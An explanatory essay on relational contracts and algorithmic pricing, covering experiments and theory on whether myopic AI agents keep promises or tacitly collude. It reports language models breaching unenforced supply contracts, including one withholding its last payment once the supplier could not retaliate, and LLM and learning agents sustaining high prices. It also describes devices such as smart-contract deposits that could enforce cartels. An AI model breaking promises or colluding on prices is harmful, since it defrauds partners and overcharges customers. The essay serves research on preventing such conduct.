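When people can't prove to a court how well work was done, they usually rely on each other's wish to do business again. Economists call this kind of informal agreement a relational contract. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) explains why firms need them. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, also paid its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of their pay came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. No court could check those opinions, so the workers had to trust the firm to pay the bonus.

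Such a promise is believable only if breaking it would cost the firm more in future business than it saves now. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, worked out what the best agreements of this kind look like. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives his condition as

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄),

where s is the total value that the relationship creates each round and s̄ is the value that the parties would create if it ended.

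Suppose a client hires a coding agent for one job per round. Careful work is worth 10 to the client and costs the agent 4, for a net value of 6. Without careful work, both get nothing. The client promises a bonus of 4 for careful work. Breaking the promise would save the client 4 now but lose it 6 in every later round, which is worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today at a discount factor of δ. The client therefore keeps its promise if δ is at least 0.4.

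| δ | Largest believable bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 |

At δ = 0, no promised bonus is believable, because a fully myopic client would refuse to pay once it had the code, however valuable the relationship. Two fully myopic agents therefore lose all cooperation that depends on such promises, and a contract can't restore it when the work is unverifiable. An episode-myopic agent can keep these promises within a long episode that has no known end, but it can also sustain tacit collusion there, which no court enforces either.

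A promise can still work when the agent receiving it is myopic. In Baker and colleagues' model, the worker's discount rate doesn't matter, because only the firm's reputation is at stake. A patient client could therefore get careful work from a myopic coding agent by paying each bonus within the step the agent cares about.

Language models do break promises when nothing enforces them. Sajja and colleagues also had models carry out unenforced supply contracts over 11 weeks, with partners programmed to comply as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer retaliate. When the prompt forbade breaches, or mentioned future dealings or other consequences,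 the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models also earned less, because much of their advantage had come from breaking the contract.

If no promise is believable, a client can pay only for what it can verify. In Baker and colleagues' model, this can lose much of the work's value. Suppose a measure of the coding agent's work misses the effect of extra care on half of all jobs and counts it double on the others, and the agent knows beforehand which kind of job it has. The measure is right on average, but the client does best by paying half the bonus it would offer on a perfect measure. The agent then makes the ideal effort on half the jobs and none on the rest, so the client gets half the value. More generally, the client gets a share of 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance in how strongly the measure responds to effort.

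Sometimes the client should ignore a good measure when setting pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary can then work better, even though anyone can verify the scores. But a fixed salary wouldn't motivate a fully selfish agent to do any of the work, so the agent must have some other reason to do the job well.

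### Do formal contracts support informal ones?

Baker and colleagues (1994) show that a sufficiently effective formal contract can make every informal one impossible, including some that would have worked perfectly. A firm that breaks an informal promise can fall back on the formal contract, so it has less to lose.

Suppose the client and coding agent could earn a total of 3 per round by using a formal contract with a rough measure. Breaking the promise would then cost 6 − 3 = 3 in each later round, so the δ needed to support a bonus of 4 rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. If δ is 0.5, the promise is no longer believable, and the availability of the formal contract reduces their total earnings from 6 per round to 3.

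But they could also combine a formal contract with a promise. If the contract gave the coding agent 3 of the 4 it needs to work carefully, the client would have to promise only 1 more. That promise is believable at any δ of at least 0.25, a lower threshold than with the promise alone. Baker and colleagues find such cases too, because formal pay can reduce the temptation to break a promise, and a better measure can make the relationship more valuable.

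*Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions* (Ganglmair, Klix and Shin, 2025) studies two firms that work together for a fixed number of rounds. The firms can cooperate informally at first because each can punish the other later, but cooperation breaks down near the end. A contract that required cooperation in the last rounds, whatever had happened before, would remove the threat of punishment, so the firms would stop cooperating in the early rounds. A contract that only narrows the firms' choices in the last rounds can leave enough room for punishment to keep them cooperating throughout. It also costs less than a contract for the whole relationship, because the firms don't pay for enforcement until later.

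Evidence from people is mixed on whether contracts replace trust or complement it. Ganglmair and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Avner Ben-Ner and Louis Putterman in which complete contracts tended to replace trust. They also cite a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, which found that formal contracts and informal cooperation between firms complement each other, and a survey of European firms that linked trust to flexibility outside the contract. The results may differ because complete contracts leave little that depends on trust, while most business contracts leave a great deal. It is also hard to tell from surveys whether contracts build trust or firms that trust each other find it easier to agree on contracts.

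Fully myopic agents have no informal promises for a formal contract to crowd out. In the example, the formal contract raises their total from 0 to 3, but it halves the earnings of agents with a δ of 0.5. The myopic agents still can't get from 3 to 6 by promising a bonus, and a better contract would help only if someone found a better way to measure the work.

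## Does a short horizon stop tacit collusion?

Two fully myopic agents lose all cooperation that depends on future business. The upside is that they should also lose tacit collusion, since they have no reason to fear a price war. But researchers have found several ways for prices to rise without that fear.

### Language models told to ignore the future

In the most direct test, Keppo and colleagues had two language-model agents sell the same product round after round. A seller that charged more than its rival lost some, but not all, of its customers. Each unit cost $1. Sellers that each maximise current profit end up charging $1.47, while a price of $1.92 would maximise their joint profit. The agents didn't know how demand depended on price. Each saw both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits.

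The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with ten runs per pairing. A smaller check used GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing.

| Sellers | DeepSeek price | Compared with $1.47 | GPT-5-mini price | Compared with $1.47 |
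|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | +22% | $2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | +10% | $2.00 | +36% |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | about 0% | $1.05 | −29% |

Both models moved in the direction theory predicts, and the DeepSeek results for two myopic sellers matched the prediction almost exactly. The main weakness is that the horizon came from the prompt rather than training, so the models may have followed the instruction in some other way.

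The GPT-5-mini results suggest that this happened. A seller maximizing current profit would not charge $1.05, because under the experiment's demand formula, a seller whose rival charged that little could more than triple its profit by raising its price to about $1.33. The patient pair also lost profit, by charging well above $1.92. GPT-5-mini may have treated the discount factor as a cue for how fiercely to compete. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers charged $1.04, almost the same as the myopic pair.

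The mixed DeepSeek pair still charged 10 per cent too much, even though in the theoretical model behind the experiment a single seller with δ = 0 is enough to rule out any high price that depends on the threat of retaliation. Giving only one seller a short horizon may therefore not prevent high prices in practice.

Part of the explanation may be that a patient seller can raise its price and wait for the other to follow. In one run, the patient seller settled at about $1.65. The demand formula puts the most profitable reply for a single round at about $1.55, because a rival's high price leaves more customers for everyone else. At those two prices, the patient seller earns about 6 per cent more than if both charged $1.47, and the myopic one about a third more. Neither has threatened the other. (The myopic seller in that run actually charged about $1.60, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

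Other changes lowered prices at least as much as making one seller myopic. When one of two patient DeepSeek sellers couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average price was 7 per cent above the competitive level. With five patient sellers, it was 3 per cent above.

### How sellers with no future reach a high price

Prices can also stay high when neither seller looks ahead. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two firms that sell identical products at a unit cost of 2. Customers will pay up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. The firm with the lower price gets all the sales, and the firms split them if their prices are equal. Each firm chooses from 100 prices about 0.1 apart, and the competitive outcome is a price of 2.03 or 2.13.

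Each firm uses a simple form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each option. The program charges the price with the highest estimate, then moves only that estimate a tenth of the way towards the resulting profit. It gives no weight to future rounds and keeps no record of the rival's prices, so it can neither anticipate retaliation nor retaliate. Even so, the median final price across 100 runs was 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06.

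The explanation begins with the initial estimates, which are random numbers between 10 and 20. No price can earn more than 8, so each price the program tries at first earns less than its estimate. The estimate then falls, and the program moves on to another price. If a firm tries 7.9 while its rival is charging less, it sells nothing, and its estimate for 7.9 drops by a tenth. An estimate that began at 15 falls below 3 after sixteen such rounds. The estimates for low prices also fall, since a price of 3, for example, can never earn more than 1.

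Suppose both firms happen to charge 8 when all their other estimates are below 3. They split the sale and earn 3 each, which is more than they expect from any other price, so both keep charging 8 and their estimates for it settle at 3. A firm that cut its price to 7.9 would win the whole sale and earn 5.9. But its estimate for 7.9 still reflects the rounds in which it sold nothing, and the program never tries 7.9 again to correct it. In one run that Asker and colleagues describe, the firms got stuck at 8.89 after 1,645 rounds.

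With everything else unchanged, they then had the program also calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned against the rival's latest price, and update all its estimates. A firm stuck at 8 would now raise its estimate for 7.9 towards 5.9. If that estimate stood at 2, it would overtake 3 within three rounds, and the firm would undercut its rival. The rival would soon do the same, and prices would keep falling. All 100 runs reached 2.13 within about 105 rounds.

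Asker and colleagues prove that this difference is general. When δ = 0, learners that calculate what other prices would have earned can settle only at a one-shot equilibrium, whereas learners that know only what they earned can get stuck at any available price.

They also ran both kinds of learner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a memory of the previous round's prices. The median final prices were:

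| What the program learns from | δ = 0 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 10 |
| Every price it could have charged | 2.13 | 6.25 |

The runs with δ = 0.95 used a coarser list of prices, on which the competitive price could be as high as 2.52, but this difference is far too small to explain the pattern. Whether the better-informed learners set competitive prices depends largely on the horizon, while for the others most of the increase occurs even at δ = 0. Giving those others a memory at δ = 0 raised their median price only to 8.75.

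Random experiments lowered prices less than one might expect. Even when programs were still picking about 40 per cent of their prices at random after 10,000 rounds, the median price once they stopped experimenting was 4.15. Prices were lower when Asker and colleagues let the programs assume that a lower price never reduces sales, and no run with δ = 0 then ended above 3.84. The share of runs that ended above the competitive level also fell with more competition, from 71.5 per cent with three firms to 12.1 per cent with five.

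Real pricing software probably uses some information about demand, so it should do better than the crudest learner. But firms have little reason to choose better-informed software. In the simulations, prices were competitive when at least one of the two firms used the better-informed learner. A firm that switches to it therefore loses a lot if its rival still uses the crude one, and gains nothing if its rival has already switched.

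### Learning in step

A program can also fail to detect the gain from undercutting because its rival keeps making the same move at the same time. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan studied this in *The Illusion of Collusion* (2026), using a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating stands for a high price and defecting for a low one. The players are "bandit" algorithms, which choose between options by comparing their average payoffs so far. They have no information that an opponent exists.

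Suppose both sellers use the same deterministic bandit algorithm. They start with the same information, so they make the same choice and receive the same payoff in every round. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each program receives only 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, never the 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end up preferring the high price, whatever the exact payoffs of the dilemma.

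If both programs keep choosing at random some fixed share of the time, each sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and in the long run both learn to prefer the low price. Programs that experiment for a while and then stop can settle on either price. If they choose at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever price has paid better, the chance of a high price shrinks exponentially with the length of that period. Under the formula given by Douglas and colleagues, that chance is below 1 per cent after 40 rounds for the standard payoffs.

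Firms don't usually want their software to experiment for ever, since every random price costs money. The programs also don't have to be identical for prices to stay high. In simulations of a common non-random algorithm, the high price prevailed in 41 per cent of games when the two sellers explored to different degrees, and in 38 per cent when one started up to 99 rounds before the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that programs' actions can become synchronized even when each program experiments independently. In their game, two players have $2 each and can put it into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. A $2 contribution returns only g dollars to the player who makes it, so each player always does better by keeping the money, although both do better if both contribute than if neither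 does.

Suppose both programs are contributing. Occasionally one tries keeping its money and does well, so its estimate of the payoff from keeping rises until it switches. The other now does badly by contributing and soon switches too. Once both are keeping their money, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for contributing hardly change, because neither program contributes often, so those estimates still reflect the time when both contributed. Contributing soon looks better again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

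The cycle can't survive enough experimentation. For programs that start with the same estimates, it disappears once the share of random choices reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 this is two-thirds, far more than the 10 per cent or less usual in practice. The discount factor, δ, doesn't appear in the formula because these programs don't remember what the other player did. Future payoffs therefore add the same amount to the value of both options and can't change which one looks better, so setting δ to zero would leave the cycle unchanged.

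This need not contradict the finding that steady experimentation leads to low prices, because the bandit algorithms average all their past payoffs equally, while these programs give more weight to recent ones. The programs also keep switching back and forth, which Douglas and colleagues would not count as having learned to collude.

### One forward-looking seller

The learners so far were poorly informed, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows that a well-informed learner can also end up charging a high price if its rival plans ahead. The learner uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns nearly as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. The rival knows this and draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution, so it never reacts to the learner's prices and can't threaten to punish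 price cuts.

Suppose the product costs nothing to make, the customer will pay up to 1, and the second seller sets its price by such a lottery. It charges exactly 1 in 37 per cent of rounds and otherwise draws a price between 0.37 and 1. The draws are set so that, across all rounds, the chance of its price being above any level p in that range is 0.37/p. If the first seller charges p, it earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average, whichever p in the range it picks. The second seller can adjust the lottery very slightly so that a price just below 1 is best for the first seller, which will learn to charge that. The second seller is then cheaper 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, when competition should have brought the price close to zero.

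The second seller needs foresight to do this. If it cared only about the current round, it would always charge slightly less than the first seller and take almost the whole 1. It holds back because constant undercutting would teach the first seller to cut its price. These results therefore show that a myopic seller gives customers little protection if its rival is patient, which fits the high prices of the mixed pairs of language models. They don't show that two myopic sellers would reach high prices this way.

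### Collusion or failed learning?

Many economists, including Calvano and his co-authors, would not call all of this collusion, because they require a scheme of reward and punishment behind the prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that this requirement is meant to separate collusion from high prices that firms charge because they have failed to maximise profit.

By that standard, the firms stuck at 8 are not colluding. Each could nearly double its current profit by undercutting but hasn't learned to. Asker and colleagues accept that their result fits no economic definition of collusion, and Douglas and colleagues call theirs only "seemingly" collusive. Banchio and Mantegazza, however, call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion. They argue that someone who saw only the outcomes couldn't tell it apart from a cartel whose members observe each other imperfectly and sometimes punish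 each other.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a better reason to question the definition. They find an equilibrium in which prices are close to the monopoly level although neither seller makes a threat. Neither could gain by choosing a different algorithm, so it is hard to call the high prices a failure to maximise profit.

Others doubt that we can learn much about real markets from these simulations. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning learns collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to a firm. Competitors must also use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested in the paper did better. Firms that coordinated this closely would probably need an explicit cartel agreement. The critics see no reason yet for competition agencies to be very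 suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusion in mind.

The objection about learning time is strong for the older learners. With δ = 0, the own-price learners took up to about 4,600 rounds to settle, which is more than 12 years of daily prices or about six months of hourly ones. With δ = 0.95, they took around four million rounds, or more than 450 years of hourly prices. Firms could shorten this by training the programs in simulation first, but they would have to simulate their rivals too. The objection doesn't work against language models. The patient DeepSeek sellers settled on a high price in about 195 rounds, presumably because they started with a good deal of knowledge about pricing.

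The need for similar programs is a more serious limitation. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level and never settled. But firms may end up with similar software without a cartel agreement, because they buy it from the same supplier. The simulations with different settings and starting dates also showed that a rough match can be enough.

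Customers pay the same whether the programs are colluding or have failed to learn, but the distinction matters a lot to a developer. A short horizon can stop the threat of a price war from deterring price cuts, but it can't make a program try a price it has wrongly rejected.

### Learning rules that keep prices down

If failed learning is the problem, one remedy is to require better learning. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the programs they study always learn to play a dominant strategy, if there is one, as long as the programs update their estimates for all actions equally fast. A program that calculates what each alternative would have earned meets this condition automatically.

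Nisan and Zerah (2026) give a more general rule in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. A price is "dominated" at a given point if some other price would have earned more in almost every round so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, in the long run, it almost never charges a dominated price. The firms stuck at 8 break this rule, because 7.9 would have earned more in thousands of rounds in a row.

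When every seller follows the rule, prices fall in stages. In the market that Keppo and colleagues used, charging more than about $1.80 is never a seller's best choice, even if its rival charges too much to sell anything. Domination-avoiding sellers therefore learn to stay at or below $1.80. Once both do, no price above about $1.61 is worth charging, and the same reasoning then lowers the limit to $1.53 and then to $1.50. A similar argument rules out prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that in markets of this kind with two identical firms, both sellers end up within two steps of the competitive price on whatever list of prices they use.

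Many standard learning algorithms already satisfy the rule, but having no regret in the sense used earlier isn't enough. Nisan and Zerah construct pairs of no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers have to buy from one of the two. An agent can use memory and still follow the rule by running a separate domination-avoiding learner for each recent history of prices.

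The rule does exclude foresight. A domination-avoiding agent can't accept a lower profit now for a higher one later, even if it can see that doing so would raise its overall profit. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents won't behave this way. It is less of a problem for a developer who wants myopic agents anyway. Under the theorem, those agents also need to learn competently about the prices they don't charge.

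However, the rule works only if all the sellers follow it. The learner that ended up charging just under 1 against the lottery could have been domination-avoiding, because that price was its best choice against a rival that planned ahead.

These agents would also defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but they would learn to cooperate under a contract that makes each defector pay the other player 1.5, because cooperating is then always the better choice. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a mediator, because delegating to it is sometimes no better than defecting, so an agent that keeps defecting may not be breaking the rule.

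Another approach targets retaliation and leaves the agents patient. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, compare an agent's behaviour after its rival cooperates with its behaviour after the rival defects. They measure the difference using total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent's action probabilities are the same in both cases and 1 if no action occurs in both. If a seller always charges $1.80 after its rival does, but drops to $1.47 after 70 per cent of the rival's price cuts, the distance is 0.7. A player using grim trigger has a distance of 1.

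During training, the method subtracts a multiple of this distance from the agent's reward. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with a large enough penalty, two Q-learning agents can't settle on an equilibrium that depends on punishing each other. A second part of the method nudges the agents towards the competitive outcome but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Together, the two parts substantially reduced collusion in simulations of both price and quantity competition.

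The penalty doesn't prevent high prices that arise in other ways. The own-price learners with δ = 0 didn't know what their rivals charged, so their distance was already zero when they got stuck at 8. The penalty might also discourage ordinary competition. When a rival cuts its price, a seller may do best to cut its own, and the penalty applies whether or not that cut is meant as punishment.

Two honest traders trained this way also couldn't credibly threaten to stop dealing with a cheat, so they would need contracts as much as myopic agents do. But a developer could apply the penalty only when an agent sets prices. The agent could then still be patient and threaten retaliation in dealings where retaliation protects cooperation that people want.

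## Could the same devices enforce collusion?

The sellers in those simulations could not make binding agreements. If they had contracts or mediators, they could use them to collude as easily as honest traders use them to cooperate.

### A contract that keeps the price up

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Each seller names a whole-number price. Sixty buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4 for it. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

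If both sellers charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120. A seller that undercuts to 3 serves all 60 buyers and earns 180, so 4 is not an equilibrium price in a one-shot game. Neither is 3, because undercutting to 2 raises a seller's profit from 90 to 120. At 2, each seller earns 60 and would earn no more by undercutting to 1, so the one-shot equilibrium prices are 2, 1 and 0. Patient sellers can hold the price at 4 by threatening to charge 0 forever after a price cut. By the grim-trigger formula, this requires a δ of at least (180 − 120)/(180 − 0) = 1/3.

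Suppose the sellers sign a contract under which either one must pay the other 60 if it charges less than 4. Undercutting to 3 then earns 180 − 60 = 120, the same as charging 4. If the payment is larger than 60, undercutting earns less than charging 4, and the only equilibrium without random pricing is for both to charge 4. If the payment is more than 120, no other price does better than 4, whatever the rival charges. The sellers don't need to care about the next round, and neither pays anything as long as both comply.

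A mediator could do the same without payments. It would set the price at 4 for both sellers if both delegated to it, and at 1 for a seller that delegated alone. A seller that refused to delegate would then earn at most 30.

The theorem about formal contracts predicts this outcome, because 240 is the most that the two signers can earn between them. The goods are worth 240 to the buyers at any price, so the contract only moves money from the buyers to the signers. When the price rises from 2 to 4, the buyers pay 240 instead of 120 and their gain falls from 120 to zero, so they would veto the contract if it needed their consent. The theorem leaves out the payoffs of everyone who doesn't sign, so it doesn't distinguish this contract from one that two traders use to stop themselves cheating each other, which may harm nobody.

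Price-fixing is also unusually easy to enforce because anyone can check a posted price, whereas an enforcer often can't tell whether a supplier worked carefully. Contracts may therefore work better for a cartel than for many of the partnerships people would like to support.

Courts generally refuse to enforce cartel agreements, so two sellers couldn't rely on a judge to collect the 60. They might not need a judge, though, because several other devices can keep prices high without a court order against a rival.

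### Everything that patience can do

Sellers may not need payments to collude if each can make a conditional commitment, which binds it to a rule that depends on the other's commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that in any finite two-player game, conditional commitments can support every payoff that patience supports in the ordinary folk theorem, even though the players meet only once.

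Their simplest example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate. If one of them switched to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer would be aggressive in the same encounter, so retaliation wouldn't have to wait for a later round.

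The lawyers respond to each other's type rather than to each other's actions. This avoids a problem that Kalai and colleagues illustrate with two shops. Each shop advertises that it will undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements. A workable commitment has to name a definite action for every commitment the other player might make.

In the general proof, each player submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. The plan is a lottery over the possible outcomes of the game. If the two plans are identical, the fractional part of the sum of the players' numbers determines which outcome the lottery picks. If the plans differ, each player takes its fallback action.

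To reach a given pair of payoffs, both players submit the same plan, which produces those payoffs on average, and choose their numbers at random. Each also picks a fallback that limits the other to the payoff that player can guarantee itself. Neither player can influence the lottery, because the other's random number makes every remainder equally likely. A player who submits a different plan gains nothing, because it then faces the other's fallback.

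In the 60-buyer market, a seller earns nothing if its rival charges 0, so it can guarantee itself only 0. The theorem therefore covers every split of every total from 0 to 240. The sellers could both charge 4 and get 120 each. They could draw lots for the whole market at a price of 4, with odds that give one of them 180 on average and the other 60. They could also charge 1, or give the goods away. Like the ordinary folk theorem, this one allows outcomes that are good for buyers as well as outcomes that are bad for them.

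Kalai and colleagues describe the commitments as voluntary because a player can decline to make one and simply play the game. This option offers only limited protection, since a seller that declined to join a price-fixing plan would still face a rival committed to charging 0. The rival couldn't withdraw that commitment, even if it regretted it.

The theorem is stated for two players, but Kalai and colleagues note that the same technique works for more if the players who punish can coordinate. That condition is easy to meet in a market like this one, because one seller charging 0 is enough to punish all the others.

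The practical requirements are harder to meet. Each player must see the other's commitment, and neither can be allowed to change their own afterwards. The players also have to settle on the same plan from a vast number, and Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening unless the players talk first. Software can make its commitments visible more easily than people can. In a model that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. A short pricing program is easy to read, but a language model is not, since nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from its code.

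### Cartels that enforce themselves

Sellers can also enforce collusion without a court by depositing money in a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically when certain conditions are met. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single user controls or can easily alter. In the 60-buyer market, each seller could deposit 61. The program would give a seller's deposit to its rival if the seller charged less than 4, and otherwise return it at the end of the round. Even fully myopic sellers would then keep the price at 4.

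Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, imagines five companies that divide a market into territories. They use smart contracts to enforce the agreement and a public blockchain to check that no company sells in another's territory. Users of public blockchains are pseudonymous, and nobody can halt the code. Schrepel cites Hitoshi Matsushima's argument that people with access to a blockchain can carry out agreements, legal or illegal, without a trusted intermediary.

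Such a cartel depends on the program receiving accurate information. A posted price is easy to supply, but a secret discount to a large customer might never reach the blockchain, so members could still cheat that way. Members also need money to deposit. They have to agree on the code beforehand, so this is explicit collusion whatever the technology.

A shared record can also help sellers collude tacitly. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017) models two established sellers, each of which can see only its own customers. When nobody comes, a seller can't tell whether there were no buyers that day or its rival secretly undercut it. Price wars therefore break out too often, which makes collusion hard to sustain. If the sellers help keep a shared record of transactions, they can see total sales and detect every secret price cut.

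This second mechanism works only through later retaliation, so it is a danger with patient sellers but not with fully myopic ones. In the same model, smart contracts also let an honest newcomer make payment depend on delivery, so buyers who would otherwise fear fraud can trust the newcomer. The newcomer can then compete with the established sellers, and buyers may end up better or worse off overall. Cong and He suggest having someone other than the sellers maintain the record, to reduce the danger of collusion while keeping the benefit of entry.

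### Promises to customers

Shops often promise to match a competitor's lower price. Economists have known since the 1980s that these promises can keep prices high, even though they appear to benefit customers. Kalai and colleagues cite Steven Salop's 1986 analysis, among others, as showing that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

Suppose both sellers in the 60-buyer market post a price of 4 and promise to match any lower posted price. If one cuts its price to 3, the other's customers claim the match and stay. Both sellers now serve 30 buyers at 3, so the one that cut its price earns 90 instead of 120. Each seller's profit is always 30 times the lower posted price, and neither can do better than to post 4.

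The sellers need no patience for this, because the match takes effect in the same round as the price cut. They don't pay each other and don't need an agreement. Customers enforce the match, since each gains by claiming the lower price. A court that ordered a shop to honour its promise would appear to be protecting consumers.

The arrangement depends on both sellers making the promise. If only one did, it could post a price of 3 and win all 60 customers, because its rival hadn't promised to match. Customers must also notice the lower price and claim the match. Suppose one seller cuts its price to 3, and a share h of its rival's 30 customers claim the match while the rest switch to the cheaper seller. The price-cutter then earns 3 × (30 + 30(1 − h)), which is more than the 120 it would earn without the cut if h is less than two-thirds. The cut is therefore profitable if most customers would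 rather switch shops than fill in a claim form. A secret discount also wouldn't trigger the promise, which covers only posted prices.

Software could make price-matching much more effective by checking competitors' prices and applying the match automatically, which would bring h close to 1. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) reports that people in laboratory experiments by Cary Deck and Bart Wilson earned more with automated price-matching than by setting prices by hand.

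### Contracts with one's own agent

A firm can also commit itself through the agent it hires. Suppose each firm in the 60-buyer market lets a fully myopic software agent set its price and chooses what to reward the agent for. If the reward is profit, the price will be 2 or lower. But each firm could reward its agent for charging 4 if the rival's agent has the same kind of reward, and for charging 1 if it doesn't. Both agents then charge 4, and each firm earns 120. A firm that gave its agent any other reward would face a rival charging 1 and earn at most 30.

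Each of the two firms has a contract only with its own agent, and neither agent looks past the current round. The firms may be as patient as any other business, and they collude through the rewards they set for their agents. Such an agent would pass a developer's test for myopia.

Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai proved a general result of this kind in 1991. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, delegation can support any outcome in which neither player randomizes, provided it is better for at least one player and worse for neither than some equilibrium of the original game that also involves no randomizing. Both sellers charging 4 meets this condition, because it gives each of them 120, while the equilibrium at a price of 2 gives each 60.

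Simpler contracts can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay cite work from the 1980s in which owners soften competition by paying managers for a mix of revenue and profit, or manufacturers soften it by selling through independent retailers.

The scheme fails if the firms can't see each other's contracts. A firm could announce that it rewards its agent for charging 4, then secretly reward it for charging 3 and earn 180. Its rival would expect this, and the price would fall back to 2 or lower. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation can't really change a game's equilibrium, and Katz returned to the problem in a 1991 paper on unobservable contracts. Fershtman and Kalai replied in 1993 that unobserved delegation can change payoffs drastically if one rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats.

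Using these devices to enforce collusion between software agents depends largely on whether a firm can prove what its agent is rewarded for and that the firm hasn't since changed the reward. Two firms that buy the same agent from the same supplier might not need much proof, particularly if the supplier doesn't let customers adjust the agent.

### Pricing rules that react at once

Many online shops already use software that sets their prices according to a rival's, which is a kind of conditional commitment. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change a price within an hour, one changed its prices daily, and two changed theirs weekly. The fast ones reacted quickly when the slow ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about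 30 per cent more.

Brown and MacKay illustrate how such software can raise prices with two sellers of similar products, who again have no costs. Each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices once and simultaneously, both charge 1 and earn 1. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.5 and earn 1.5.

Now suppose each seller follows the rule "charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price", so both end up charging 1.5. If one seller fixed its price at 1.25 and the other stayed at 1.5, the price-cutter would earn about 1.56, which would make the cut worthwhile. But under the rule, the other seller immediately lowers its price to about 1.42, and the price-cutter earns only 1.46. Neither seller can earn more by abandoning the rule.

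This rule follows a competitor's price part of the way down, as an ordinary shop might, so it doesn't look like a threat. In a submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown describe a rule with the same slope, under which a firm cuts its price by 1 cent for every 3-cent cut by its rival. They note that many current algorithms have this simple form, and warn that authorities may struggle to detect such uses of software without seeing the software.

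The rules must react before a price-cutter has gained much from its cut, and the sellers must leave them in place for a while. High prices aren't inevitable, since Brown and MacKay prove that rules of this form can support almost any pair of prices, including very low ones. They still expect high prices because a rule that moves a seller's price in the same direction as its rival's discourages price cuts. In simulations where sellers tried random rules and kept those that raised their profits, prices mostly ended above the competitive level. For the five retailers, a model fitted to the data suggests a more modest effect, with differences in pricing technology raising average prices by about 5 per cent.

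One seller with such software can be enough to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) pair a fast seller with a slow rival that cares only about its profit in the current period. In their example, the competitive price is 1 for both sellers, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2. The fast seller's software charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the software immediately switches to its most profitable response.

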